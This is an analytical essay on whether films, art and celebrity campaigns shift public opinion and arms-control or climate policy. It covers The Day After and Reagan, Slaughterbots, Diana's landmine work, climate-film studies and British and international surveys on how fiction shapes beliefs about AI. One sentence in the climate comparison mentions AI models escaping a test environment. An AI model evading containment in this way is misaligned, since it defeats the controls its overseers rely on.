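Many viewers judged the film by opinions they already held. Overpeck describes two politically active families that a news programme interviewed. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called the film propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called it a slap in the face for people who had been complacent. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, and neither changed its mind.

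ABC's later series *Amerika*, about life under Soviet occupation, appealed to the other side. Adams polled its viewers too. EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank, reported that the share who thought the United States spent too much on its military fell from 45% to 42%. The two dramas were expensive and had opposite politics, and neither changed opinion much.

### What the film did to Reagan

The surveys can't show whether the film changed Reagan's mind, because one viewer's opinion can change a lot even when the average doesn't. The evidence has to come from what he wrote and did.

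Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called the film "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". Writers who credit the film with influencing him often quote this line but omit his conclusion, already his policy, that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

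By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan was thinking about how to use the film. "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda but we're going to take it over," he wrote. Secretary of State George Shultz would go on ABC straight afterwards and explain that the film showed why the government should carry on as it was. Shultz did so, and Reagan's standing rose, which suggests that the plan may have worked, though Adams's survey can't separate the interview's effect from the film's.

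The same diary entry gives some support to the opposite view. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them, and he and Shultz discussed setting up new channels to Moscow. He also attended a briefing that day on America's plans for nuclear war and called it "a most sobering experience".

David Craig, who puts the most weight on this period, argues in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War* (2023) that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and that the film, the briefing and the crises of that autumn together pushed him to act. Early in 1984 his speeches became much friendlier towards the Soviet Union, and summits followed. Reagan took films seriously. Earlier in 1983 he had asked his top general whether a hacker could really break into military computers, as in the thriller *WarGames*.

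Craig quotes Reagan saying that the events in the briefing resembled those in the ABC film. The quotation comes from Reagan's memoir, published in 1990, and the comparison does not appear in his diary entry for the day of the briefing. By 1990 he had signed the treaty and knew the outcome, so his recollection is weaker evidence of a connection than a note made at the time. The better-known story that Reagan sent Meyer a telegram saying the film had played a part in the treaty is even weaker evidence, because Meyer said in 2010 that the telegram was a myth.

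Before the film came out, Reagan had already expressed several of the views that admirers credit to it. Intondi (2024), in *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, says that the film, the 1982 rally and the freeze movement helped lead Reagan to argue that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan had said almost exactly that in a radio address in April 1982. In March 1983, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he also called for the eventual elimination of all nuclear weapons. He had proposed the central idea of the 1987 treaty, removing both sides' medium-range missiles from Europe, in November 1981.

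Arms control also got worse immediately after the broadcast. On 23 November, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles because the first American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Reagan could have delayed their deployment but did not. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

Reagan's change of tone may have had other causes. In early November NATO had run Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Reagan's national security adviser later recalled that the president was thinking about the Soviet reaction during a trip to Asia that month. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Reagan discussed a direct line of contact outside the bureaucracy two days after he got home.

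Craig writes that the Soviets came within seconds of launching a war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to dispute that Able Archer nearly caused one, though he accepts that some people in the West sincerely believed it had. A false alarm could have sobered Reagan as much as a real one, so it would still be an alternative explanation to the film.

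The treaty took four more years and a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Apocalypse Now — and Then*, a review of Craig's book, former arms control negotiator Lauder gives much of the credit to NATO's strategy of deploying missiles while offering to negotiate them away. Soviet television did not show *The Day After* until 1987, when relations had already improved, so the film can hardly explain why Moscow signed. Craig is more careful in his book than in his article, and concedes there that "no one would claim that The Day After singularly changed the President's mind".

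The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* suggests that no television programme has done more than the film for "public and presidential consciousness of nuclear danger". That is reasonable, because consciousness of a danger is mostly a matter of how much people think about it. The film probably made nuclear war, which already horrified Reagan, more vivid to him at a time when other events were also alarming him. There is very little evidence that he would have refused the 1987 treaty without the film.

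### *Slaughterbots* and the talks on autonomous weapons

FLI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film lasting under eight minutes, in November 2017. It begins with a sales presentation for palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small explosive into the skull. It then cuts to news reports of unknown attackers using the drones to kill politicians and students. Afterwards, Russell appears as himself and asks viewers to help prevent such weapons.

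Campaigners timed the film's release for the week when governments held their first formal expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed the film at an event there, and it soon passed two million views on YouTube. Like the freeze activists, the makers had an organised movement and a specific demand, but they could also write the film themselves, so viewers could hardly miss its purpose.

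Writing their own script also exposed them to criticism. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the individual parts were realistic but the scenario was not. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such drones to slaughter civilians, or that terrorists could easily get large numbers of them. He also expected defences to appear, and wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop drones that small.

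Russell, Anthony Aguirre and two colleagues replied in the same magazine that arms makers were already working towards such weapons, that no good defence against a large swarm existed, and that cheap weapons made in bulk tend to spread. Scharre was more convincing about the particular scenario, since the film leaves out any attempt at defence, but the film-makers' case did not depend on every detail. If small, cheap armed drones can choose their own targets, a treaty might be worthwhile even if nets stop many of them.

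Nine years later, no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding agreement by 2026, and governments gave the Geneva group until that year to work out what an agreement might contain. But the group works by consensus, so any member can block a result, and Russia and the United States have both resisted a binding ban. The war in Ukraine has also given armies a strong reason to want more autonomy in drones, because jamming can cut the link to a human pilot.

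This record doesn't prove that *Slaughterbots* failed. The film may have helped persuade some of the 166, although a large group of countries was already asking for a ban before it came out. There appears to be no survey of its audience like those from 1983. Even if the film had convinced every delegate, the consensus rule would still have allowed any one government to block a treaty.

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a Netflix thriller about a single nuclear missile heading for Chicago, drew an official reaction. In the film, American interceptors have a 61% chance of hitting their target, and they fail. According to Bloomberg, the US Missile Defense Agency disputed this portrayal in a memo to staff, pointing out that interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. The agency was defending its equipment, so the memo doesn't indicate any interest in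 disarmament.

### Diana and the landmine ban

Landmine talks had stalled in the same UN forum. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict mines, and a group of governments that wanted a complete ban decided to negotiate one elsewhere. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing country to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had been working towards this since six charities formed the coalition in 1992.

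Diana went to Angola with the Red Cross in January 1997, three months after Axworthy set the deadline. Photographs of her in a visor and body armour, walking along a cleared path in a minefield, were published around the world. A junior British defence minister called her a "loose cannon", which brought the trip more coverage. In August she met mine survivors in Bosnia. She died in Paris on 31 August, the day before governments met in Oslo to negotiate the treaty. They adopted the text on 18 September and signed the treaty in Ottawa in December.

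Diana therefore can't have started the process or set its timetable. She may have won over hesitant governments, made the subject familiar to people who had never thought about it, or made it embarrassing to weaken the text in Oslo so soon after her death. These effects are plausible but hard to measure. Britain is the most likely example, because the Conservative government resisted a total ban and the Labour government elected in May 1997 supported one. But Labour had promised action against landmines in its manifesto, and might have made that promise without her.

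Scholars of the landmine treaty have mostly given Princess Diana a supporting role. The political scientist Richard Price, for example, attributed the ban to an international network of campaigners who persuaded governments to see mines as an unacceptable weapon. The Nobel committee gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams. Williams and her colleagues supplied expertise and pressed for a ban, while Canada and its partners ran a negotiation that opponents could not veto. Diana drew attention to the issue while governments were deciding whether to join.

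Princess Diana had some advantages in campaigning against landmines that a Hollywood actor who signs a statement on superintelligence lacks. She could sit beside real victims, and the solution took one sentence to explain. Most countries that signed the mine ban treaty were also giving up a weapon of limited military value to them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving because they thought they might need mines again.

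### What the cases share

| | *The Day After* | *Slaughterbots* | Diana's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing campaign | Nuclear freeze movement | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | International Campaign to Ban Landmines |
| Demand | Both superpowers stop adding nuclear weapons | A binding ban on autonomous weapons | A complete ban on anti-personnel mines |
| Willing governments | Reagan wanted fewer weapons but opposed a freeze | Many, but not the leading military powers | Canada and a large group of allies |
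| Result | A treaty on medium-range missiles after four years, and no freeze | No treaty in force after nine years | A ban within the year, without the US, Russia or China |

In all three cases, an organised campaign with a short, simple demand was in place before the film or the celebrity arrived. These conditions may be necessary, but *Slaughterbots* met both and no treaty has followed. The landmine campaign also had governments that were prepared to negotiate without the countries that refused. The freeze movement did not achieve a freeze, which the White House was unwilling to agree to. Reagan instead signed a different agreement that he had proposed himself.

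Campaigners for an AI treaty are also short of willing governments, but Canada's solution of going ahead without the largest armies would not work well for them. A landmine ban does some good even without those armies, because fewer mines end up in the ground when other countries give them up. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would not bind the countries most likely to build it.

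All of these cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember *The Day After* partly because a treaty came later. Stanley Kramer's *On the Beach* (1959) ended with the extinction of humanity, and the British film *Threads* (1984) was bleaker than *The Day After*, but few people credit either with changing a president's mind. Overpeck mentions more than a dozen films with nuclear themes. The Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, which are among the treaties AI campaigners cite most, came about without a comparable film.

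Suppose one film a year warns about dangerous weapons for 40 years, and governments sign eight arms treaties in that period for unrelated reasons. Every treaty except perhaps the earliest will have several of these films in the five years before it. Someone looking back from any of those treaties will find a film to credit, even though none of the films influenced it.

Intondi goes further and cites the fact that "we are all alive right now" as one of the clearest signs of the film's success. But we would also be alive if the film had done nothing and deterrence, luck or Gorbachev had prevented the war. A fairer test would list warning films and celebrity campaigns without regard to what followed, count how many preceded a treaty, and compare the results with those for similar weapons that attracted no film. Nobody appears to have done this for arms control, and with so few treaties the answer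 would probably still be uncertain.

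## What the climate movement's art and films achieved

Climate campaigners have worked with artists, film-makers and celebrities for much longer than AI campaigners have, and researchers have tested some of the results more rigorously than they tested *The Day After*. Several films, stories and speeches made people more concerned or curious about the climate, and one film led people to spend money. When researchers followed up, the effect had usually faded within days or months.

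### Kinds of campaign

Some arts campaigns target institutions. Culture Declares Emergency and Music Declares Emergency ask people who work in the arts to declare a climate emergency, and Liberate Tate opposed BP's sponsorship of the Tate galleries in Britain. A gallery can drop an oil sponsor even if its visitors' opinions stay the same, so opinion surveys are the wrong way to judge such a campaign. AI campaigners could put similar pressure on a museum or film festival that takes money from an AI company.

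Good Energy advises screenwriters on bringing climate change into their plots. Rice University's *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture*, a 2026 report on research, says that climate change has appeared in more films over time but not in a larger share of short stories. Advice to screenwriters might explain the difference, since screenwriters and short story writers follow the same news. But films and short stories differ in many other ways, and nobody has shown that the advisers caused the rise in films.

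Just Stop Oil attacked artworks to get attention. Research described by the University of Copenhagen (2025) suggests that disruptive climate protest gets attention but also provokes a backlash. Peaceful marches avoid the backlash, but one of the researchers, Clara Vandeweerdt, said they barely get noticed even when they are large. The research concerns disruptive protest in general, and people may react differently to an attack on a painting than to a blocked road. PauseAI faces the same choice between getting attention and avoiding a backlash whenever it plans a demonstration.

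Researchers have studied films and public art more than any of these, mostly because the audiences are easy to find and survey.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In Roland Emmerich's film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and starts a new ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, saw the trailers and realised he could survey Americans before and after the release. His paper, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), used two national surveys, one a week before the film opened and the other four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film, so that he could compare them with people who had not.

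Of those who had seen the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to expect extreme weather, to support climate policy and to say they would change their own behaviour. The differences remained after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political factors. In a later account of the research, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he concluded that a film can have a social impact "at scale".

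This comparison is not conclusive evidence that the film changed viewers' minds. People who were already worried about the climate had more reason to buy a ticket, and controlling for their politics removes only part of that self-selection. The most convincing result is that viewers were more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age, because that is the film's plot and an unusual thing to believe beforehand.

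The film's effect on national opinion was also small. About 10% of Americans saw it in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Leiserowitz mentions a third survey, four months after the release, but doesn't report its results.

For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues had 300 cinema-goers in Norwich, England, fill in half a questionnaire before the film and the other half straight afterwards. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and keener to do something about it, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had before. Lowe and his colleagues found that viewers had trouble separating the science from the fiction, and some seem to have concluded that if the film was far-fetched,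 the real danger was too.

This is a reason to doubt that a thriller about AI will help the cause, since viewers may find the most exciting version of a disaster the easiest to dismiss. *Writing Doom* may avoid the problem because its characters reject the usual film plots and discuss how a superintelligence might really behave, but it lacks most of the spectacle of a thriller.

People in the Norwich study answered the same questions twice in one evening, and may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. But that would not explain why they thought extreme events less likely, so this finding is probably more reliable.

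Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart also studied visits to six websites about global warming. Traffic rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two scientific institutes launched their pages about the film on the day it opened, so they missed the first week of interest. The AI film *Artificial* opens on Christmas Day. If interest follows the same pattern, it will start to rise around 15 December, and campaigners who wait for the film to open will miss the first third of that period.

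### Al Gore's film and carbon offsets

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary built around a lecture on climate change by Al Gore, the former US vice-president. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema-goers and students and found that they were more willing to cut their emissions after seeing it. According to The Conversation, a follow-up a month later found little change in what they did.

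The economist Grant Jacobsen had a way of studying behaviour without asking anyone about the film. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, looked at sales of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects such as tree planting or renewable energy that are meant to cancel out the buyer's own emissions. He proceeded as follows:

1. The film's distributor gave him a list of all 1,389 American zip codes (postal districts) where a cinema had shown it.
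2. Carbonfund, a non-profit that sells offsets, gave him records of 12,902 purchases from March 2006 to March 2008, with each buyer's zip code.
3. He took the 3,917 zip codes with at least one purchase and split them into those within ten miles of a zip code that had shown the film and those farther away. About three-quarters were near.
4. He compared how purchases changed in the near and far areas in June and July 2006, when the film took 82% of its American box office.
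5. He checked whether purchases in the two groups had moved together at other times.

Economists call this method "differences in differences". To use invented numbers, suppose monthly purchases rose from 100 to 180 in the near areas, a factor of 1.8, and from 50 to 60 in the far ones, a factor of 1.2. The far areas lacked easy access to the film, so purchases in the near areas would probably have grown by a factor of about 1.2 without it. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the film increased purchases by an estimated 50%.

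Jacobsen's simplest version of the calculation was an equation for each group in each month:

ln(offsets per person) = α + γ₁ × Close + γ₂ × (Close × Period) + ω + ε

Close is 1 for the near areas and 0 for the far ones, and Period is 1 in June and July 2006 and 0 in other months. The constant α is the starting level. The term γ₁ covers any lasting difference between the two groups, for example if people near the cinemas were always keener on offsets. The term ω covers anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as people buying offsets as Christmas gifts, and ε is random variation. The remaining term, γ₂, is the film's effect. It was about 0.40, and because the equation uses logarithms, that means an increase of e^0.40 − 1, or roughly 50%.

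More complicated versions of the analysis gave increases of 45% and 63%. The effect was largest within five miles of a showing and shrank with distance until about 15 miles, roughly an hour's round trip by car. Carbonfund did no paid local advertising, so its own marketing is unlikely to explain the pattern.

This design largely avoids the self-selection that biases comparisons of viewers with non-viewers. Gore's admirers were more likely to see the film, and the distributor favoured liberal areas, but lasting differences like these cancel out. If the film didn't cause the rise in sales, something else must have raised them near those cinemas in exactly those two months. Local reviews and publicity might have done so, though they were arguably part of the film's effect.

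The effect was weaker and less certain in the third and fourth months, and close to zero by October. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered a year, so satisfied buyers should have come back the following summer, but Jacobsen found no sign that they did. Carbonfund emailed customers often but did not remind them that the year was up, and he wondered whether a reminder would have helped. Campaigners could easily test reminders on people who have signed a petition.

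The 50% increase was also small in absolute terms, at 182 extra offsets from Carbonfund, worth $16,150. Jacobsen estimated that if other sellers saw the same increase, Americans bought about $646,000 of extra offsets, which is under 3% of what the film took at the box office from June to September. Those offsets would have covered a year's emissions from about 5,500 of the country's more than 100 million households. He concluded that the film could have mattered for the climate only if the offsets were a sign of a wider change in opinion or behaviour.

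AI campaigners could copy this study's method cheaply. Team Human asks for a postcode with each signature on its pledge. If *Artificial* opens in some places and not others, the Center for AI Safety could compare the number of signatures near cinemas showing the film with the number farther away, before and after Christmas. This would be better evidence than counting sign-ups after a film, and it would not require a survey.

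### Art at the Paris climate talks

Artists gathered in Paris in late 2015 while governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. The World Economic Forum (2015) called their festival, ArtCOP21, a "conference of creative parties", a pun on the talks' official name, the Conference of the Parties. The festival listed 551 events in 54 countries. The best-known work was Olafur Eliasson's *Ice Watch*, in which blocks of ice from Greenland melted in front of the Panthéon. A separate group, Brandalism, put spoof advertisements in bus stops, and Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the group's targets included Air France.

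For *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?* (2019), the psychologists Laura Sommer and Christian Klöckner collected questionnaires from 874 people at 37 works, including *Ice Watch*. People rated how strongly each work made them feel ten emotions, including hope, awe, guilt and anxiety, and answered questions about what it made them think about. Sommer and Klöckner then used a statistical method called cluster analysis to group works that had produced similar emotions.

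The works fell into four groups. Participatory and colourful works made people happy but did not make them think much. Dark works about death and destruction provoked guilt, anxiety and helplessness. A third group provoked no strong feelings. The last group, called "the awesome solution", scored highest on hope, inspiration and reflection about the viewer's own part in climate change. *Ice Watch* was not in this group, which contained only three works: a carpet of flowers made from upcycled material, a whale, and a piece about bees.

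Sommer and Klöckner advised artists to move away from dystopia and towards beauty and solutions, but they based this on very little evidence. Only 62 people had answered questions about the three works behind this advice, and the researchers looked for what the works had in common after they knew which ones had scored well. They questioned each person once, with no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the art had changed anyone. They have a reasonable answer to the criticism that they surveyed only environmentalists, because many works stood in streets, parks and science museums, where people came across them by chance, and most visitors did not know they were at a climate festival.

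In a second analysis of the same survey, *Visual art inspired by climate change*, Klöckner and Sommer (2021) found that people who reflected more on a work also supported climate policies more, and that the link was strongest among those who cared least about the environment. This would be good news for campaigners if reflection caused the support. But the support may have caused the reflection, since people who support climate policy probably have more to think about when they look at climate art, and Klöckner and Sommer say they cannot tell from their data. Both pleasant and unpleasant feelings were associated with policy support, which is a reason not to give up on dystopian art yet.

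Few other researchers have studied live art about the climate. In *Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts*, Moula, Natsi and colleagues (2026) searched five databases, excluding film and fiction, and found 16 studies that met their criteria. They are optimistic about what the arts can do, but several of the studies relied on what visitors said about themselves. At one environmental art festival, for example, 41% of those questioned said they intended to change their behaviour, but the researchers did not report whether they did.

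None of this research helps show whether art influenced the Paris Agreement. Sommer and Klöckner questioned museum visitors and passers-by, not negotiators, and governments had done most of their preparation before the festival. The ice in *Ice Watch* melted during the talks, but that timing doesn't show that the work led to the agreement. Crediting *The Day After* with Reagan's treaty involves the same mistake.

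### Short stories and an Oscar speech

According to Colby College's *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, the literature scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson asked 161 readers of climate fiction about the 19 works they had read between them. Many said the books had made the crisis feel more urgent, and some imagined the characters as their own descendants. But in *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018), he warned that most of the works left readers associating climate change with intensely negative emotions, which might discourage them from acting.

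He and five colleagues then ran an experiment, which Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* describes as the first on the effects of reading climate fiction. They ruled out self-selection by randomly assigning people to read one of two very different climate stories or an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. One of the climate stories, "The Tamarisk Hunter", is set in a bleak future.

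Compared with the Wallace group, readers of either climate story became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers questioned the same people a month later.

In Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson cautioned against concluding that all climate fiction has only a brief effect. That is fair, because a short story takes minutes to read, whereas a novel takes days and people often discuss it with friends. But the experiment had the advantage of making people read the story, which publishers can't do.

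Leonardo DiCaprio had a much larger audience on 28 February 2016, when he accepted an Oscar and told 34.5 million live viewers that climate change was "the most urgent threat facing our entire species". In *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy*, Leas, Althouse and colleagues (2016) compared how much people tweeted and searched about climate change that day with a prediction, based on past trends, of how much they would have done so without the speech.

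More than 250,000 tweets mentioned climate change or global warming in one day, 636% more than predicted. Google searches for "climate change" rose by 261% and stayed higher for four more days. News coverage rose by an estimated 54%, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no increase.

The researchers noted that the rise in tweets on the day of DiCaprio's speech was 3.2 times the average daily rise during the Paris talks. But the talks lasted 13 days and tweets averaged 200% above normal, so the talks generated about four times as many extra tweets in total as the day of his speech, assuming a similar normal level. The response to his speech was still remarkable for a single actor.

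Searches for "hottest year", a phrase from his speech, more than quadrupled, while searches for "electric car" and "carbon tax", which he had not mentioned, stayed at their usual level. A star who warns about AI at an awards ceremony might therefore prompt many people to look up superintelligence, but few would learn about a treaty unless the star mentioned one.

Leas and his colleagues measured attention and did not claim to measure opinion. Someone may search for "climate change" out of worry, or to find arguments against an actor who annoyed them. The researchers estimated about 320,000 extra searches, fewer than one for every hundred people who watched the ceremony live, and some people will have searched more than once.

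### Gloom in 63 countries

The largest test of climate messages helps explain why frightening ones spread, though it did not use films or celebrities. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to do one of 11 short exercises or read a literary passage. One exercise showed people "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Others explained the scientific consensus, made the problem feel closer to home, or had people write a letter for a child to read in the future.

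Afterwards the researchers asked participants about their belief in climate change, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and their willingness to share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, participants could do a dull task to get real trees planted, which involved searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page funded one tree, up to a maximum of eight.

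The gloomy messages raised people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1%, and even people who doubted climate change became more willing. But the same messages reduced the number of trees people planted, and made people with low to moderate belief in climate change less supportive of climate policy. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting on average. The largest increases in belief and policy support were only 2.3% and 2.6%.

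The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted less because they wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of them appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy messages were not among the five. People who had just read about a catastrophe may also have seen no point in planting a tree.

For AI campaigners, the loss of support among doubters is more worrying than the tree-planting result. Drew Spartz's YouTube video took off after he put "murder" in the title, and the 63-country test suggests that alarming material spreads well even among people it does not persuade. Campaigners who judged their videos by shares would choose the gloomy message and might not notice that it was putting off people who weren't yet convinced.

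| Work | Design | Main effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, US | Surveys comparing viewers with others | 83% of viewers concerned, against 72% | No later result given |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, UK | Same 300 people before and after | More concern, less belief that extreme events were likely | Measured the same day |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Offset sales near and far from showings | About 50% more sales | Two to four months |
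| ArtCOP21 | One questionnaire, no comparison group | Stronger reactions to some works than others | Not measured |
| Two short stories | Random assignment | Small to medium rise in concern | Not significant after a month |
| DiCaprio's speech | Actual tweets and searches against a forecast | 636% more tweets, searches more than tripled | Searches higher for four more days |
| Gloomy messages | Random assignment in 63 countries | 12.1% rise in willingness to share, fewer trees | Not measured |

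### Whether Al Gore made climate partisan

Gore was Bill Clinton's vice-president and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000. Critics say that by becoming the most famous voice on climate change, he led Republicans to see it as a Democratic cause. This is plausible because most people can't check a climate model themselves, so they rely partly on whether they trust the person telling them about it, and many Republicans did not trust Gore.

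American belief in global warming fell after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, but the timing fits the financial crisis of 2008 better than a backlash against the film. Smith and Leiserowitz cite surveys in which the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening dropped by 14 percentage points between 2008 and 2010. The film came out in 2006, and opinion seems to have moved the other way at first. Jacobsen quotes Pew Research Center polls in which the share who blamed human activity for warming rose from 41% to 50% between June and July of that year. It would be odd for a backlash to take two years to start, and the financial crisis gave Americans more immediate things to worry about.

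Other research also counts against the charge. An analysis of American attitudes to climate change, described in The Conversation, found that the public saw the problem as more urgent when the media mentioned the film more, and that the parties moved closer together on the issue after its release. Jacobsen found that the film appeared to sell slightly more carbon offsets in conservative areas than elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against the charge, since the people who buy offsets in a conservative county may well be its liberals.

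Reactions from the film's admirers are less informative. *Al Gore's movie* (Steig, 2006), a climate scientist's account of a preview in Seattle, called the film "decidedly non-partisan" apart from a few subtle references to the Bush administration, but climate scientists were not the people Gore needed to win over.

All this evidence concerns the film, so it doesn't settle whether Gore himself made the issue partisan. He had been speaking about the climate for many years by 2006, and comparing opinion just before and just after the film would miss any damage he had already done. The issue could also have become partisan without him, because climate policy involves taxes, regulation and the oil and coal industries, on which the parties already disagreed. The film probably did not split Americans, but nobody can say how they would have divided if a prominent Republican had led the campaign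 instead.

A film can become associated with a political party even without a politician in it. Leiserowitz found that *The Day After Tomorrow*, which seemed to portray the Bush administration badly, affected how viewers said they would vote. AI campaigners have some protection against seeming partisan as long as their signatories include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. That protection would weaken if one politician became as closely identified with a superintelligence ban as Gore was with climate change. Holly Elmore of PauseAI feared this would happen if Donald Trump took up her slogan.

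### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI safety campaigners have deliberately borrowed from the climate movement. A co-founder of the climate group 350.org now directs Humans in Control. Advocates of an alliance with artists' unions defend it by comparing it to environmentalists and local residents opposing the same coal plant. Sceptics of mass campaigning also draw on the movement's history, citing plastic straw bans as an example of governments acting for show.

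But climate campaigners can show people the harm they warn about more easily than AI campaigners can. Eliasson could bring melting ice to Paris and let people touch it. Leiserowitz thinks *The Day After Tomorrow* worked largely because it gave people concrete pictures of climate change, which they had imagined as slow and distant. AI has caused real incidents, such as models escaping a test environment, but they leave little to photograph, and the extinction that campaigners fear has no early stage that an artist could show. AI campaigners have to ask people to imagine it, which makes the problem that Lowe found in Norwich harder to avoid.

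Climate artists can also rely on a scientific consensus, since hardly any climate researchers doubt that humans are warming the planet. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction. An AI campaign can truthfully say that many experts are worried, but it has no equivalent of the consensus message that Vlasceanu and her colleagues tested.

The climate movement also had more time. The Paris talks were the UN's 21st annual climate conference, and the artists who went there joined an established movement and a negotiation already under way. If each film raises concern for only a few months, a movement can compensate by releasing new ones year after year. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years don't have that long. A brief rise in concern would help them mainly if it coincided with a vote or a summit, and AI treaty talks have not started.

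But AI campaigners have an easier task in one respect. Cutting emissions affects how people travel, eat and heat their homes, and much of the climate research measures whether they will make such changes. Under a ban on superintelligence, ordinary people could keep using the AI they already have. They would only need to support the ban and care enough to tell a politician. The disappointing results for offsets and trees therefore matter less for AI than the effects on policy support, which were small but mostly positive.

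However, the climate movement may already have enough public support. In the 63-country study, participants' average support for climate policies was about 72 out of 100, and majorities backed them in every country. Many of the samples were not representative, but the pattern was consistent enough for Vlasceanu and her colleagues to suggest that change may have to come from governments first. In the United States, after decades of films, art and celebrity speeches, only 29% of people were "very worried" about climate change, according to Leiserowitz, quoted in The Nation (2025). Most people can agree with a cause for years without treating it as urgent, and politicians can tell when this is the case.

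## What science fiction does to beliefs about AI

Film-makers showed audiences dangerous AI long before anyone campaigned for a treaty. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984) a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to hunt the survivors. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of a list of films about AI. Most people who hear a campaign's warning have therefore already watched a similar story as entertainment.

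### Where people say they learn about AI

In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries how they learned about AI. Films and television shows came third, at 40%, just behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%). One American respondent complained that nobody seemed to watch science fiction, where "it ALWAYS ends badly". Only 13% of respondents mentioned their own experience of products that use AI.

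People in richer countries were the most worried. When asked what emotions AI brought to mind, about three in ten people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France expressed worry, compared with 9% in India and 11% in Nigeria. Hollywood films reach all these countries, so films alone are unlikely to explain the gap. However, the Indian and Nigerian samples came from online panels, which overrepresent people in cities.

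*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in Britain on eight common stories about AI, four hopes and four fears, taken from an earlier study of English-language fiction and commentary. Respondents said whether they had heard each story in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
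|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and in relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Computers make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| We prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
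| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Our bodies become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Nearly half of respondents had heard the story closest to the campaigns' message, in which computers become "more powerful than us". 30% thought it likely and 16% thought it unlikely. The 30% may include people who expect powerful computers to be useful, because "more powerful" does not mean hostile or out of control. About 62% of respondents did not think they could influence how AI develops, and one wrote, "That shit's out of the bottle now." Such fatalism may be a bigger obstacle to a treaty campaign than doubt about the danger.

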